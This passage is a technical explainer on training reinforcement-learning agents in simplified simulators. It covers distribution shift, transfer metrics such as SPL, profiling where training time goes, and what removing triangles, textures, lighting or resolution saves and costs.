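# Training reinforcement-learning agents in simplified simulators and running them on full-detail observations

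## Simulators, observations and distribution shift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a score for the result, and adjusts itself so that later actions score higher. This takes hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of steps, and a physical robot gathers experience slowly and breaks things while learning. Researchers therefore do much of the training in simulators, which compute how a virtual world responds to each action and, for a robot that works from a camera, draw the images the camera would record.

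For agents that act on images, *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) identifies rendering those images as the bottleneck, now that graphics processors handle the physics quickly. Developers simplify the simulator by using fewer triangles, plain colours, flat lighting, smaller pictures or fewer objects, so that the agent gets more experience per hour. The agent may then fail in a richer simulator or on a real robot, because the images there look different from the ones it learned from. Researchers call such a difference between training inputs and later inputs a distribution shift.

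### Agent, state and observation

For a small wheeled robot that has to find a red kettle in a kitchen, the agent is the learning program and the environment is everything the program acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation (here a camera image) and picks an action, such as "forward 25 cm" or "turn left 30 degrees". The environment then returns a reward and the next image. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts it. An episode is one attempt, from a starting position until the robot succeeds or runs out of time.

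*Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026) uses almost exactly this task in virtual houses. Its agents receive 128 × 128 pixel images, choose among five actions and have 200 steps to reach an object such as a bed. They earn 10 points for success and 1 for each metre of progress towards the goal, and lose 0.01 per step.

The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over an episode. Most methods discount later rewards by a factor γ a little below 1:

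return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner the agent reaches it. In an example from the book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. J(π) is the average return of a policy π over many episodes.

An observation contains much less information than the state, which is the full description of the situation, including where the robot and the kettle are and how far each cupboard door is open. The simulator stores the exact state, but a camera image shows only part of it. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot entirely in simulation to open doors. The simulator had the exact position of the door handle relative to each hand, but the policy that ran on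 the robot had only a colour camera and the robot's own joint and motion readings.

The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process. In its short form it has five parts, (S, A, O, T, R):

- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- O is the observation function. O(o | s) gives the probability of image o when the state is s. In a simulator, this is the renderer's job.
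- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. This is the physics.
- R is the reward for taking an action in a state.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Fuller definitions of a Markov decision process add the discount factor, the starting positions and a separate symbol for the set of possible images.

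### What a renderer draws

A simulator stores the kettle's shape as a mesh, a set of flat triangles joined along their edges. Using more triangles makes the kettle look rounder but takes more computation. A texture is a picture laid over the mesh to give it colour and pattern, such as wood grain or a printed label. Without one, each surface has a single colour.

Lighting ranges from none, where every surface keeps its plain colour, to ray tracing, which follows light as it bounces around the room. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the simulator Isaac Sim, which uses ray tracing, with Gazebo Classic and early versions of MuJoCo, which draw simpler images through an idealised camera and so leave out effects such as lens flare. Resolution is the number of pixels in an image. A 64 × 64 image has 4,096 pixels, and a 512 × 512 image has 64 times as many.

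In a depth image, each pixel holds the distance to the nearest surface instead of a colour. A red kettle and a blue one of the same shape give the same ideal depth image, so differences in paint and pattern don't matter. This is a large part of the appeal of depth images, and Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth leaves a smaller gap between simulation and reality than colour does. A gap remains because real depth sensors return noisy values and lose patches of the picture on shiny surfaces, such as a polished kettle.

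Simulators often keep two shapes for each object: a detailed mesh for drawing and a crude one, perhaps a few boxes or spheres, for computing collisions. Simplifying the drawn mesh changes the observation function O, while simplifying the collision shape changes the transition function T. If the collision shape of a kitchen table is one solid box, the robot can no longer drive between the table's legs, even if the rendered image still shows the gap. The phrase "we reduced the geometry" can therefore refer to either change.

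### Changing the picture and changing the physics

Suppose someone retiles the kitchen. The observation function changes from O to some O′, while S, A, T and R stay as they were: "forward" still moves the robot 25 cm, and the kettle is still where it was. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) already framed the problem this way, with a parameter that affects only the observation function. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, work out what follows from it. Combine the renderer with the policy, and the result is a rule for how the agent behaves in each state:

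b(a | s) = Σ π(a | o) · O(o | s), summed over all images o

Cherepanov and colleagues prove that running π on the images produces the same distribution of states and actions as running b directly on the states. Retiling turns b into some b′, and any loss of return is exactly the difference between b and b′ on an unchanged task. In other words, new tiles can do harm only by changing what the agent does. If the action probabilities stay the same, the change costs nothing, however drastic it looks to a person. (The proof covers policies that react to the current image alone. A policy with memory also carries earlier images forward, so its action in a given state depends on how it got there.)

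Small changes in b can add up. If the robot needs ten correct moves in a row, and the policy picks each one with probability 0.99 in the old kitchen and 0.90 in the new one, its chance of getting all ten right falls from about 90% to 35%. A robot can usually make some errors and still complete a real task, but mistakes also carry it into places it rarely visited in training, where it does even worse. For policies that learn by copying an expert, *Physical AI* cites a known result that, with an error rate of ε per step, the extra loss over an episode of T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. The result is specific to imitation, but the mechanism is the same here.

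Suppose instead that the tiles stay the same but the floor is wet. The wheels slip, and "forward" moves the robot 15 cm. Each state still produces the same image, but T has changed. *Physical AI* lists overshooting, sluggish movement and unexpected slipping as the typical symptoms. A fault in the observations tends to show up as a sensible plan carried out in the wrong place, or as failures under particular lighting or materials. One can check the physics by sending identical commands to both systems and comparing the motion. A retiled kitchen passes this test. The robot may well hit the table more often there, but only because it steers differently.

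*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an object's appearance as part of the state. This convention is valid, but under it retiling changes the state and leaves O fixed, so the statement that new textures alter only O no longer holds. The paper still separates photorealism (light, shadows) from physical realism (friction, gravity), which is the distinction that matters in practice.

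### The transfer gap

The transfer gap of a policy is its performance on training observations minus its performance on deployment observations:

gap(π) = J(π, O) − J(π, O′)

Both terms use the same policy, with no further training in between, which is called zero-shot transfer. If the physics changes too, the difference can still be computed, but it no longer isolates the effect of the images.

*A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau et al., 2025) also uses a signed difference, and requires the same performance measure in the simulator and after deployment. Aljalbout and colleagues take the absolute value, which is less useful because a policy that does better after deployment also gets a positive gap.

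A small gap can mean that the policy transfers well or that it performed badly even before transfer, as Cherepanov and colleagues point out, so the gap is of little use without the two scores behind it. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) suggests that one might prefer an algorithm with a lower test score if its gap is smaller, since its performance in a new setting is easier to predict. That makes sense when nobody knows the deployment setting in advance, but when the setting is known, the score there is surely what matters.

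The size of the distribution shift also does not determine the size of the performance gap. Srivastava and colleagues tested an agent trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, in four houses. Replacing only the goal object with another of the same type shifted the images' colour distribution by about one grey level out of 255, and the success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting shifted it by about five levels, but the success rate was 0.95.

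### Success rate and SPL

Return mixes progress, penalties and bonuses, so navigation studies usually report success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. When Cherepanov and colleagues applied filters such as a change of brightness or hue to a two-dimensional platform game, the distance travelled fell by only 11.7%, but the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11. Success rate can also mislead. In the same game, a policy that only holds down "right" and "jump" succeeds 59% of the time despite a very poor return.

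SPL, short for success weighted by path length, also takes account of the route. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed it:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeds and 0 otherwise, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest path, scores 0.5, and so does one that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.25. The first two agents behave very differently but have the same SPL, which is a good reason to report success rate as well.

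Papers define success differently. Anderson and colleagues want the agent to announce that it has finished and, by default, to be within two body widths of the goal, measured along a path it could travel. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives three metres as the typical threshold. Srivastava and colleagues count a success as soon as the object is visible and within 1.5 metres in a straight line, without requiring an announcement. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) describes further limits of SPL: it varies a lot between samples, ignores time spent turning on the spot, and does not allow comparisons between datasets whose shortest paths differ greatly in length.

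In transfer tests, replacing the goal object can change ℓᵢ. A wider kettle, for example, brings the goal closer, whereas new tiles don't affect ℓᵢ. In the houses of Srivastava and colleagues, swapping the goal object changed the shortest distance to its surface by up to 0.49 metres, so they use the path lengths from the original house for any measure of this kind.

### What removing detail does

If a developer simplifies the kitchen simulator described earlier to make it run faster, three things can go wrong, and each needs a different fix.

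Simplifying an image may remove information. At 64 × 64 pixels, a kettle on the far worktop can disappear. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that a line-shaped goal object vanished about half the time in a maze game whose images shrink from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 before they reach the agent. Objects can also remain visible but become impossible to tell apart. Without tiles and posters on the kitchen walls, the view of the north wall may match the view of the south wall, a problem known as perceptual aliasing. A policy that reacts only to the current image must then behave identically in both places, even if the kettle is to the left in one and to the right in the other. More training on the same images cannot fix this, but giving the agent memory might, as might having it move towards the worktop for a closer look.

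In other cases, the information is present in both kinds of observation but looks different. In the simplified kitchen, the kettle is flat red on flat grey, while in the real one it has highlights and stands on speckled granite. A person would find the kettle in either, but the network has learned from only one set of pixel values, and nothing in training determined its response to the other. When Srivastava and colleagues changed only the materials of walls, floors and ceilings, keeping the floor plan, objects and starting positions the same, mean success across eight types of agent fell from 0.94 to 0.66. A policy that handles both versions can exist here, so the remedy is to change the training or the images.

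The third possibility is that the agent learns a misleading cue. In the flat simulated kitchen, the kettle may be the only red object, so "drive towards red" earns full reward. In a real kitchen with a red towel by the door, the robot would then drive to the towel. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar experiment. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line, and it went for the gem 89% of the time.

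Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated the experiment with a hundred agents that differed only in their random starting conditions, and concluded that the agents identified the goal through a more or less arbitrary colour channel of the image. They also retrained agents on plain black backgrounds instead of textured ones. Far more agents chose a green line over the yellow gem than chose a red line over it when the backgrounds were textured, but the difference was much smaller on black. So removing background detail can change which cue an agent learns, even when the goal object stays the same.

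These effects overlap. The agents of Srivastava and colleagues each trained in a single house, and some may have used the colour of a wall as a landmark, in which case repainting also removed a cue. An agent's behaviour helps somewhat to distinguish the cases, because an agent that lacks information also struggles in its training environment, while one that relies on a misleading cue does well there and then heads competently for the wrong thing. Da and colleagues similarly distinguish missing information from mismatched representation, but in their account the agent lacks information in the real world, because many simulators give it a perfect description of the state. When the simulator provides simplified images, the agent lacks information in the simulator instead.

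### Detail that appears and detail that disappears

Usually, observations lack detail in training and gain it later. *Rendering-Free Event Frame Simulation for Fast Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a flying robot with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. Its policy learned without rendered images and succeeded in 83% of trials in plainly drawn rooms. When the researchers made the same rooms look like a sports hall by adding floor markings, panelled walls and ceiling lamps, success fell to 70%. These additions doubled the number of active pixels without changing the geometry. The drop was far steeper in the platform game, where agents that Cherepanov and colleagues trained on a black background lost 93% of their success rate when photographs replaced it.

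Simplifying observations after training can also hurt performance, even though a simpler scene has less in it to confuse the agent. This could happen when a team trains in a rich simulator and runs its routine tests in a fast, plain one. In the same platform game, setting colour saturation to zero cut the success rate by 98%, and making the image blockier cut it by 34%.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, studied this direction in Atari video games. They took agents trained on the full games and tested them on variants that people find no harder, some with altered colours and some with simpler play. Across 17 games, every type of agent scored lower on the variants. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that agents learn to infer the ball's position from the paddle's, which they can't do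 in a variant where the paddle stays still while the ball approaches. But the motionless paddle changes T as well as the picture, as do the stopped cars in the variant of the road-crossing game Freeway, so the overall drop in scores in these games does not measure the effect of appearance alone.

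## Measuring where the training time goes

Simplifying a simulator saves time only if the simulator is what makes training slow. If the computer spends most of its time updating the neural network, a developer who removes the kitchen's textures gains almost nothing and still risks the failures described above. Rendering is the bottleneck in some setups, as *Physical AI* holds, but in several recent ones the network takes far longer than the renderer. Developers should time their own setup before they remove anything from it.

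### Four costs per frame

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour et al., 2025) divides training on images into four parts: physics, rendering, inference and learning. Inference runs the camera image through the policy network to choose the next action. Learning, which the paper calls the policy update, runs the collected images through the network again and adjusts its weights.

MuJoCo Playground is a toolkit for training robots on a single graphics processor (GPU). Zakka and colleagues measured the speed of the same task four times, adding one part each time, to find how much time each part takes. In the task below, a robot arm uses a 64 × 64 colour image to pick up a cube. They ran it on an RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card.

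| What runs | Frames per second | Microseconds per frame | Cost of the added part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, with random actions | 64,000 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Physics and rendering | 36,900 | 27.1 | 11.5 |
| The same, plus inference | 36,000 | 27.8 | 0.6 |
| The same, plus learning | 15,600 | 63.9 | 36.2 |

The subtraction works only on times, not speeds. Learning accounts for 57% of the total time, physics for 24%, rendering for 18% and inference for 1%. Subtracting speeds would wrongly suggest that rendering takes longer than learning, because adding rendering lowers the speed by 27,100 frames per second, while adding learning lowers it by only 20,400.

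Learning takes so much longer than inference partly because it processes each image repeatedly. The policy network processes an image once when the agent acts, but with Zakka and colleagues' settings, learning goes over each batch of images eight times. It also trains a second image network, which estimates future reward. In their other image-based task, balancing a pole on a cart, the physics runs more than 20 times faster, but the images still need processing. Learning took 91% of the time in that task and rendering took 6%.

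Published speeds can therefore refer to either simulator throughput, which counts physics and rendering, or training throughput, which counts all four parts. *Galactic* (Berges, Szot and colleagues, 2023) reports both for its simulator of household robots. On eight GPUs, the simulator alone ran at 421,194 steps per second, and training ran at 108,806. Training throughput also depends on the network. The paper's largest experiment, which used an 18-layer image network, ran at about 30,000 steps per second.

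### Large Batch Simulation

In 2020, the fastest published system for training navigation agents in realistic buildings took three days on 64 GPUs to process 2.5 billion frames. Shacklett, Wijmans and colleagues processed the same number in about a day and a half on one GPU, though the trained agents performed slightly worse (*Large Batch Simulation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021).

Their agents learned PointGoal navigation, in which the agent knows its own position and heading and must reach a point given by coordinates. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the point. The buildings were three-dimensional scans of real interiors, with high-resolution textures and up to 600,000 triangles each. Some agents had a depth camera and others a colour camera.

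The older system ran separate copies of a simulator called Habitat-Sim. Each copy kept its own building in memory and drew its own small images. A GPU is fast only when it does thousands of calculations at once, and drawing one small image is too little work to keep it busy. The copies also used a lot of memory, since a single building can take gigabytes. The baseline ran four environments per GPU.

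Shacklett and colleagues replaced the copies with one program that handles up to 1,024 environments together. It uses batch rendering, sending the GPU a single request for all the environments' images, which the GPU draws as tiles of one large picture. The picture stays in the GPU's memory, where the network reads it. Up to 32 environments share one stored copy of a building, and the program keeps loading new buildings in the background so that the agent still learns from the whole collection. The GPU also discards triangles outside the camera's view before drawing an environment, and does this while it draws another.

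A faster simulator would have helped little with the old network, so they changed the network too. They cut the input from 128 × 128 pixels to 64 × 64, replaced a 50-layer image network with a nine-layer one, used lower-precision arithmetic, and trained on each batch of experience once instead of twice. Larger batches mean fewer weight updates for the same number of frames, which slowed learning per frame. They made up most of the loss with larger update steps and a different optimiser.

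The table gives training throughput on one RTX 3090, an older consumer card, and converts it into the time needed for 2.5 billion frames.

| Simulator and network | Depth: frames per second | Depth: hours | Colour: frames per second | Colour: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old simulator, large network | 180 | 3,858 | 140 | 4,960 |
| Old simulator, small network | 2,800 | 248 | 990 | 701 |
| Batch simulator, large network | 2,300 | 302 | 2,000 | 347 |
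| Batch simulator, small network | 19,900 | 35 | 13,300 | 52 |

At the old speed, one card would have needed more than five months to train a depth agent and nearly seven to train a colour agent. For depth, changing only the network made training roughly 15 times faster, changing only the simulator made it 13 times faster, and changing both made it 110 times faster. The comparison is imperfect because the version with the old simulator and small network also ran 64 depth environments instead of four and skipped loading textures, which a depth camera doesn't need.

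To see how this affected performance, Shacklett and colleagues tested the agents in unmodified Habitat-Sim. On the test set, depth agents reached the goal in 97.3% of episodes, compared with 98.2% for the older system, and colour agents in 95.7%, compared with 97.7%. SPL, which also accounts for route length, fell more, from 0.944 to 0.915 for depth and from 0.920 to 0.837 for colour. Returning to 128 × 128 images raised colour SPL only to 0.856, so the smaller network probably caused most of the loss.

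This was an easy transfer test because both simulators rendered the same scanned buildings. That also makes the result interesting to anyone planning to simplify a simulator, because the images and the network got smaller while the buildings kept their triangles and, for agents that used colour images, their textures.

### Triangles and textures

A scanned building can have far more triangles than a 64 × 64 image has pixels, so most triangles cover less than one pixel, but the GPU still has to process every triangle in view. Shacklett and colleagues conclude that rendering speed at low resolution depends on how fast the GPU processes triangles, and hardly at all on the work of colouring pixels. When they switched to AI2-THOR, a collection of rooms with much simpler geometry, the training speed of depth agents rose from 19,900 to about 25,000 frames per second, though the agents' tasks were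 also different.

Complex geometry still slows newer renderers. The developers of Madrona, the batch renderer that MuJoCo Playground uses, report more than 100,000 images per second for simple scenes and more than 10,000 for geometrically complex ones, at 128 × 128 pixels on one GPU.

Textures slow training by filling the GPU's memory. Colour agents ran at 13,300 frames per second, compared with 19,900 for depth agents, because Shacklett and colleagues had to cut the number of environments from 1,024 to 256 to fit the textures. With fewer images to process together, the GPU runs less efficiently at everything. They found that the extra work of looking up colours was not the cause, since geometry processing takes long enough to hide that work.

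Their timings fit this explanation. Going from depth to colour added about 35 microseconds per frame, and 21 of those were in inference and learning, which don't use the building's textures. (Colour images have three channels instead of one, but that changes only the first layer of the network.) Memory may not explain the whole slowdown, however. In their eight-GPU runs, depth and colour agents both used 128 environments per GPU, and colour was still 19% slower on one type of card and 40% slower on another. The colour agents also trained on a different set of buildings, which could account for some of the difference.

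*Isaac Lab* (2025) reports that its batch renderer produced colour images as fast as depth images and handled several thousand environments, whereas separate cameras of either kind ran out of memory beyond 48. So removing textures may speed up training a great deal when memory is short, but hardly at all otherwise.

It may also be possible to free GPU memory without changing the images. *PRIOR* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots that walk using depth images, describes moving the stored images from the GPU's memory to the computer's main memory. This raised the number of environments that fitted on a 24 GB card from 512 to 1,024.

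### The speed-up limit

Suppose that simulation, meaning physics and rendering, takes a fraction f of the training time, and that a developer makes it k times faster. If everything else stays the same, training speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

This is Amdahl's law. Even if simulation becomes free, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

In the fast version of Shacklett and colleagues' system, inference and learning took nearly 60% of the time. If simulation took no time, training would be at most 1/0.6 = 1.67 times faster, and 2.5 billion depth frames would take 21 hours instead of 35. Doubling simulation speed, a more realistic goal, would make training 1.25 times faster and reduce it to 28 hours. With the 50-layer network, inference and learning took over 90% of the time, so even deleting every texture and most of the furniture from the buildings would make training at most 1/0.9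 = 1.11 times faster, reducing it from 302 hours to 272.

Checking that the parts add up to the total can reveal missing time. For the depth agents, the published times add up to 38.6 microseconds per frame, but 19,900 frames per second works out to 50.3 microseconds per frame, so the breakdown leaves out about 12. If that time belongs to neither simulation nor the network, the limit is closer to 1.5 than to 1.67.

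The formula also assumes that changing the simulator doesn't change how long the network takes to run. In the older system, simulation and rendering took about 26% of the time for depth agents, so the formula limits the speedup to 1.35 times. Yet the batch simulator made training about 13 times faster with the same large network and image size, mainly because of memory. The old system ran only four environments, so it fed the network tiny batches, and inference took 3,969 microseconds per frame, compared with 99 with the batch simulator. Lower-precision arithmetic and making a single pass over each batch in learning also contributed to the speedup. A simplification can therefore exceed the limit if it frees memory, but not if it only saves drawing time.

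Timings are also harder to interpret when parts of training run at the same time. In Galactic, the main processor computes the physics while the GPU draws images and runs the policy. The physics finishes first, so Berges and colleagues call it "free". A profiler would still show time spent on physics, but speeding it up would not shorten training. *FlashSAC* (2026) describes a common shortcut of measuring the environment and the learning algorithm separately and adding the two times. This is reasonable if they take turns, but the sum is too large if they overlap.

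### From simulation to learning

As simulators have become faster, the neural network has come to take up a larger share of training time. In MuJoCo Playground, if rendering took no time, training would be 1.22 times as fast on the cube-picking task and about 1.06 times as fast on the pole-balancing task. If neither physics nor rendering took any time, training on the cube task would be about 1.7 times as fast.

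In *FlashNav*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how training time shifts from simulation to learning as the number of simulated robots grows. Their simulator moves robots over a flat map and gives them distance readings instead of images, which makes it fast enough to train a navigation policy in under a minute on one GPU. They increased the number of simulated robots from 64 to 1,024 and kept the learning settings fixed. The simulator alone became between 3.9 and 8.2 times faster across five types of robot. Training, which they measured for one of the five, became only 1.69 times faster, so its throughput relative to the simulator's fell from 72.3% to 31.4%.

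If simulation and learning ran one after the other, those percentages would be the simulator's share of the training time, and the speed-up limit would have dropped from 3.6 to about 1.5. These limits are approximate because FlashNav overlaps the two to some extent. The overlap doesn't change much, though, since the overlap and a better way of preparing stored data together shortened a run by 7%.

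*ReForge* (2026) reports a similar change in video streaming, where an agent chooses the quality of the next piece of video. Moving the simulator to a GPU cut the environment's share of training time from 87.4% to 44.5%, while learning's share rose from 9.3% to 43.7%. *ReForge* estimates that even the fastest simulator could make training only about eight times as fast as it was originally, which is consistent with the 7.9 that Amdahl's law gives for a share of 87.4%.

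Comparing training throughput with two renderers of different speeds shows whether rendering is the bottleneck, without timing the rendering itself. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*. The difference in throughput shrank as the policy network grew, until rendering was no longer the bottleneck. Their simulator already drew cars as plain boxes and lanes as flat strips, so simplifying it further would have achieved little, and they changed how the policy learned instead.

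Simulation speed still limits training on some tasks. *CRESSim-Neo* (2026) presents a simulator for surgical robots, which have to handle soft tissue and flowing blood. The simulator ran a simple pole-balancing task at 2.03 million steps per second, but a task that involved pushing a soft object ran at only 8,860. In most of the heavier tasks, training ran nearly as fast as the simulator alone, so almost any saving in simulation would shorten training. But much of that saving might have to come from simplifying the physics, which would change the transition function and not just the image.

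Rendering's share of the time can also differ widely between tasks that look alike. *RoboScope Kit* (2026) reports times for testing robot policies, not training them. Rendering took 3% of the time on LIBERO, a set of robot-arm tasks, and 43.5% on another benchmark. Eliminating rendering time would speed up the first by a factor of 1.03 and the second by 1.77. In one of the paper's measurements, a single inference took 55 milliseconds, but the GPU was computing for only 26 of them and spent the rest waiting for instructions. Better software could recover some of that time without changing the simulator.

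### Timing a real run

A program can hand work to a GPU and continue before the GPU has finished, so a timer stopped at that moment gives too low a figure. Wang and colleagues ran 100 warm-up steps and then timed 1,000 more, waiting for the GPU to finish its work before starting and stopping the timer. Shacklett and colleagues timed their system with an already trained policy, because environments reset so often early in training that the figures would have been unrepresentative.

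Processing more frames per second doesn't always produce a good policy sooner. When Shacklett and colleagues went from 1,024 environments to 4,096, training ran only 20% faster and the final SPL was slightly lower. The time each setup takes to reach the same score is a safer comparison. On one RTX 3090, their colour agents passed an SPL of 0.80 within 10 hours. The old system had reached 0.40 by then, or 0.65 with the small network.

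*Squint* (Almuzairee and Christensen, 2026) makes this kind of comparison for a robot arm that learns from a wrist camera. Agents with smaller images needed just as many frames to learn but processed them faster. The best results came from rendering each image at 128 × 128 and then shrinking it to 16 × 16, which worked better than rendering it directly at 16 × 16. Since the renderer still produced the larger image, the time was saved in the network and in storing the images.

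## What each simplification saves and what it removes

Once developers know which part of training is slow, they can decide what to remove from the simulator. The usual candidates are triangles, textures, lighting, pixels, colour and objects. Some of these removals save a lot of time in one renderer and almost none in another, and they take very different information out of the agent's observations.

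### Fewer triangles

How much work each extra triangle adds depends on the type of renderer. A rasteriser, the usual type, finds which pixels each triangle covers, so its work grows with the number of triangles. A ray tracer instead sends a ray from the camera through each pixel and searches a tree of nested boxes for the first surface the ray hits. Doubling the number of triangles adds only about one level to the tree, so the work depends mainly on the number of pixels.

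In *High-Throughput Batch Rendering for Embodied AI*, Madrona's developers Rosenzweig, Shacklett and colleagues built a ray tracer and a rasteriser and ran both on scenes of about seven thousand to several million triangles. The largest scenes were furnished homes averaging 7.6 million triangles, or more than 450 per pixel of a 128 × 128 image. On an H100, a data-centre GPU, the ray tracer drew about 25,000 images of these homes per second at that size. At 256 × 256 it was 22 times faster than the rasteriser. Data-centre GPUs have little of the special circuitry that rasterisers need. On a consumer RTX 4090, the rasteriser was faster in the simpler scenes and the ray tracer was competitive in the more detailed ones.

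Cutting triangles therefore speeds up rendering most with a rasteriser, especially on a data-centre GPU. With a ray tracer, it may barely help. *Isaac Lab* reports that a camera that measures distances by casting rays ran at nearly the same speed on meshes of 20,000 and 200,000 faces. The paper recommends casting fewer rays rather than simplifying the mesh.

A smaller mesh can also save time outside the renderer. *NavVerse* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for robots that must find their way out of buildings and along streets. Its indoor scenes averaged 21.8 million faces. An automated process cut this to 2.2 million by merging small faces, deleting redundant edges and rebuilding the surfaces, while keeping the original textures and materials. Scenes then loaded faster, and the time needed to build a navigation mesh, a map of where the robot can go, fell from 705 milliseconds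 to 107. The paper reports no gain in rendering speed. The 0.6 seconds is saved once per map rather than once per frame, so it helps a benchmark with a hundred indoor scenes but would be negligible in a training run that spends millions of steps in the same few buildings.

*Megaverse* (Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues, 2021) builds landscapes out of cubes and merges neighbouring cubes into larger boxes at the start of each episode. The outer surfaces stay where they were, so the agent should lose nothing. Petrenko, Wijmans and colleagues measured the effects of merging and batch rendering separately and together, which helps show how geometry interacts with other computational demands. They ran these tests on one GTX 1080 Ti, in a task where agents collect objects on hilly ground.

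| Version | Frames per second | Microseconds per frame |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20,700 | 48.3 |
| Merged cubes only | 29,600 | 33.8 |
| Batch rendering only | 45,700 | 21.9 |
| Both | 210,000 | 4.8 |

Merging the cubes made the simulator 1.4 times faster without batch rendering and 4.6 times faster with it, although the time saved per frame was similar, at 14.5 and 17.1 microseconds. The speedup was greater with batch rendering because the other delay was gone, so a similar saving made up a larger share of the frame time. A developer who drops a simplification after seeing a small speedup may therefore be giving up too early.

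Petrenko and colleagues attribute the slowdown from unmerged cubes to the physics simulation, which ran on the CPU. Their result is therefore evidence that using fewer pieces speeds up collision checks, but not that using fewer triangles speeds up rendering on the GPU.

With a coarse mesh, the agent sees a kettle with a polygonal outline, and thin parts such as the handle may be missing. In *PyBatchRender*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2026) point out that much of this detail is invisible in small images anyway, and they mention level of detail, a common computer graphics technique that uses coarser meshes when the image is small. Losing the handle is more serious for a robot arm that has to grip it than for a robot that only has to drive up to the kettle.

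### No textures

Textures mostly use GPU memory, so removing them helps when it lets more environments run at once. If there is already enough memory, removing them may save almost nothing.

Removing textures saves memory, but the agent loses everything that exists only as a pattern on a surface, such as labels, posters, signs and wood grain. In one *NavVerse* task, the robot has to find a type of place, such as a bank or a café. Wu and colleagues made 101 shopfronts for this task by turning pictures into shallow reliefs. Without their textures, a bank and a café would differ only in the shape of the relief, and the task would become nearly impossible.

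Driving seems to need textures much less. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) trained a driving policy on images without textures or lighting, in which vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians are plain boxes. It compared this policy with one that received the exact positions of nearby road users instead of images. At medium traffic density, the image policy left the road about as rarely (a rate of 0.018 versus 0.020), but it reached somewhat fewer goals (11.2 versus 12.8) and caused more collisions (a rate of 0.060 versus 0.037).

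But the boxes for pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles each have their own hue, so the policy can tell them apart by colour alone. It could not do this with camera images, because real pedestrians wear all sorts of colours. This kind of simplification removes information but also adds a label that disappears at deployment. Yin and colleagues' policy did well on road layouts from real recordings, but they drew those layouts in the same style. They leave real camera images to later work.

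### Flat lighting

Flat lighting skips the work of computing shadows and reflections. To draw a shadow, a renderer must check whether anything stands between a visible point and the light, which takes a second drawing pass from the light's position or an extra ray for each pixel. Reflections take even more rays. It is hard to say how much time flat lighting saves, because published speeds rarely separate lighting from the rest of the rendering.

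Developers may now give up realistic lighting too readily. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that the vast majority of agents train with simple shading and often without shadows. Yet their ray tracer drew nearly 100,000 images per second on an RTX 4090 in all but the most detailed scenes, which is faster than most neural networks can use them. They suggest using the spare time for better lighting or for imitating the faults of real sensors. Rudakov and colleagues say PPO can use at most 30,000 to 50,000 frames per second on the same card, and they consider it a poor use of effort to push rendering beyond 50,000 to 100,000. Their library still lacks moving shadows because the obvious way to add them would bring back much of the overhead they had removed.

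Flat lighting removes shading, which shows which way a surface faces, and shadows, which show where things touch. From overhead, a gripper 3 cm above the worktop can look almost the same as one resting on it, except for the shadow. Flat lighting should therefore hurt stacking and inserting more than driving across a room. It also removes highlights and dark corners, which the robot will see in a real kitchen.

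To avoid the computation that shading requires, *Pictura* paints the faces of each box in different colours and varies their brightness with distance, so that the policy can infer a car's direction and range without a light source in the scene. This works in the simulator, but, like the hues, these cues do not appear in that form in real images.

### Lower resolution

A smaller image takes less time to draw, less memory to store and less work for the network.

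Drawing time falls more slowly than the number of pixels. *PyBatchRender* drew 61,000 images per second at 512 × 512 and 1.6 million at 64 × 64, so cutting the pixels to a 64th made drawing only 26 times as fast. Some steps, such as placing the objects, take the same time for an image of any size.

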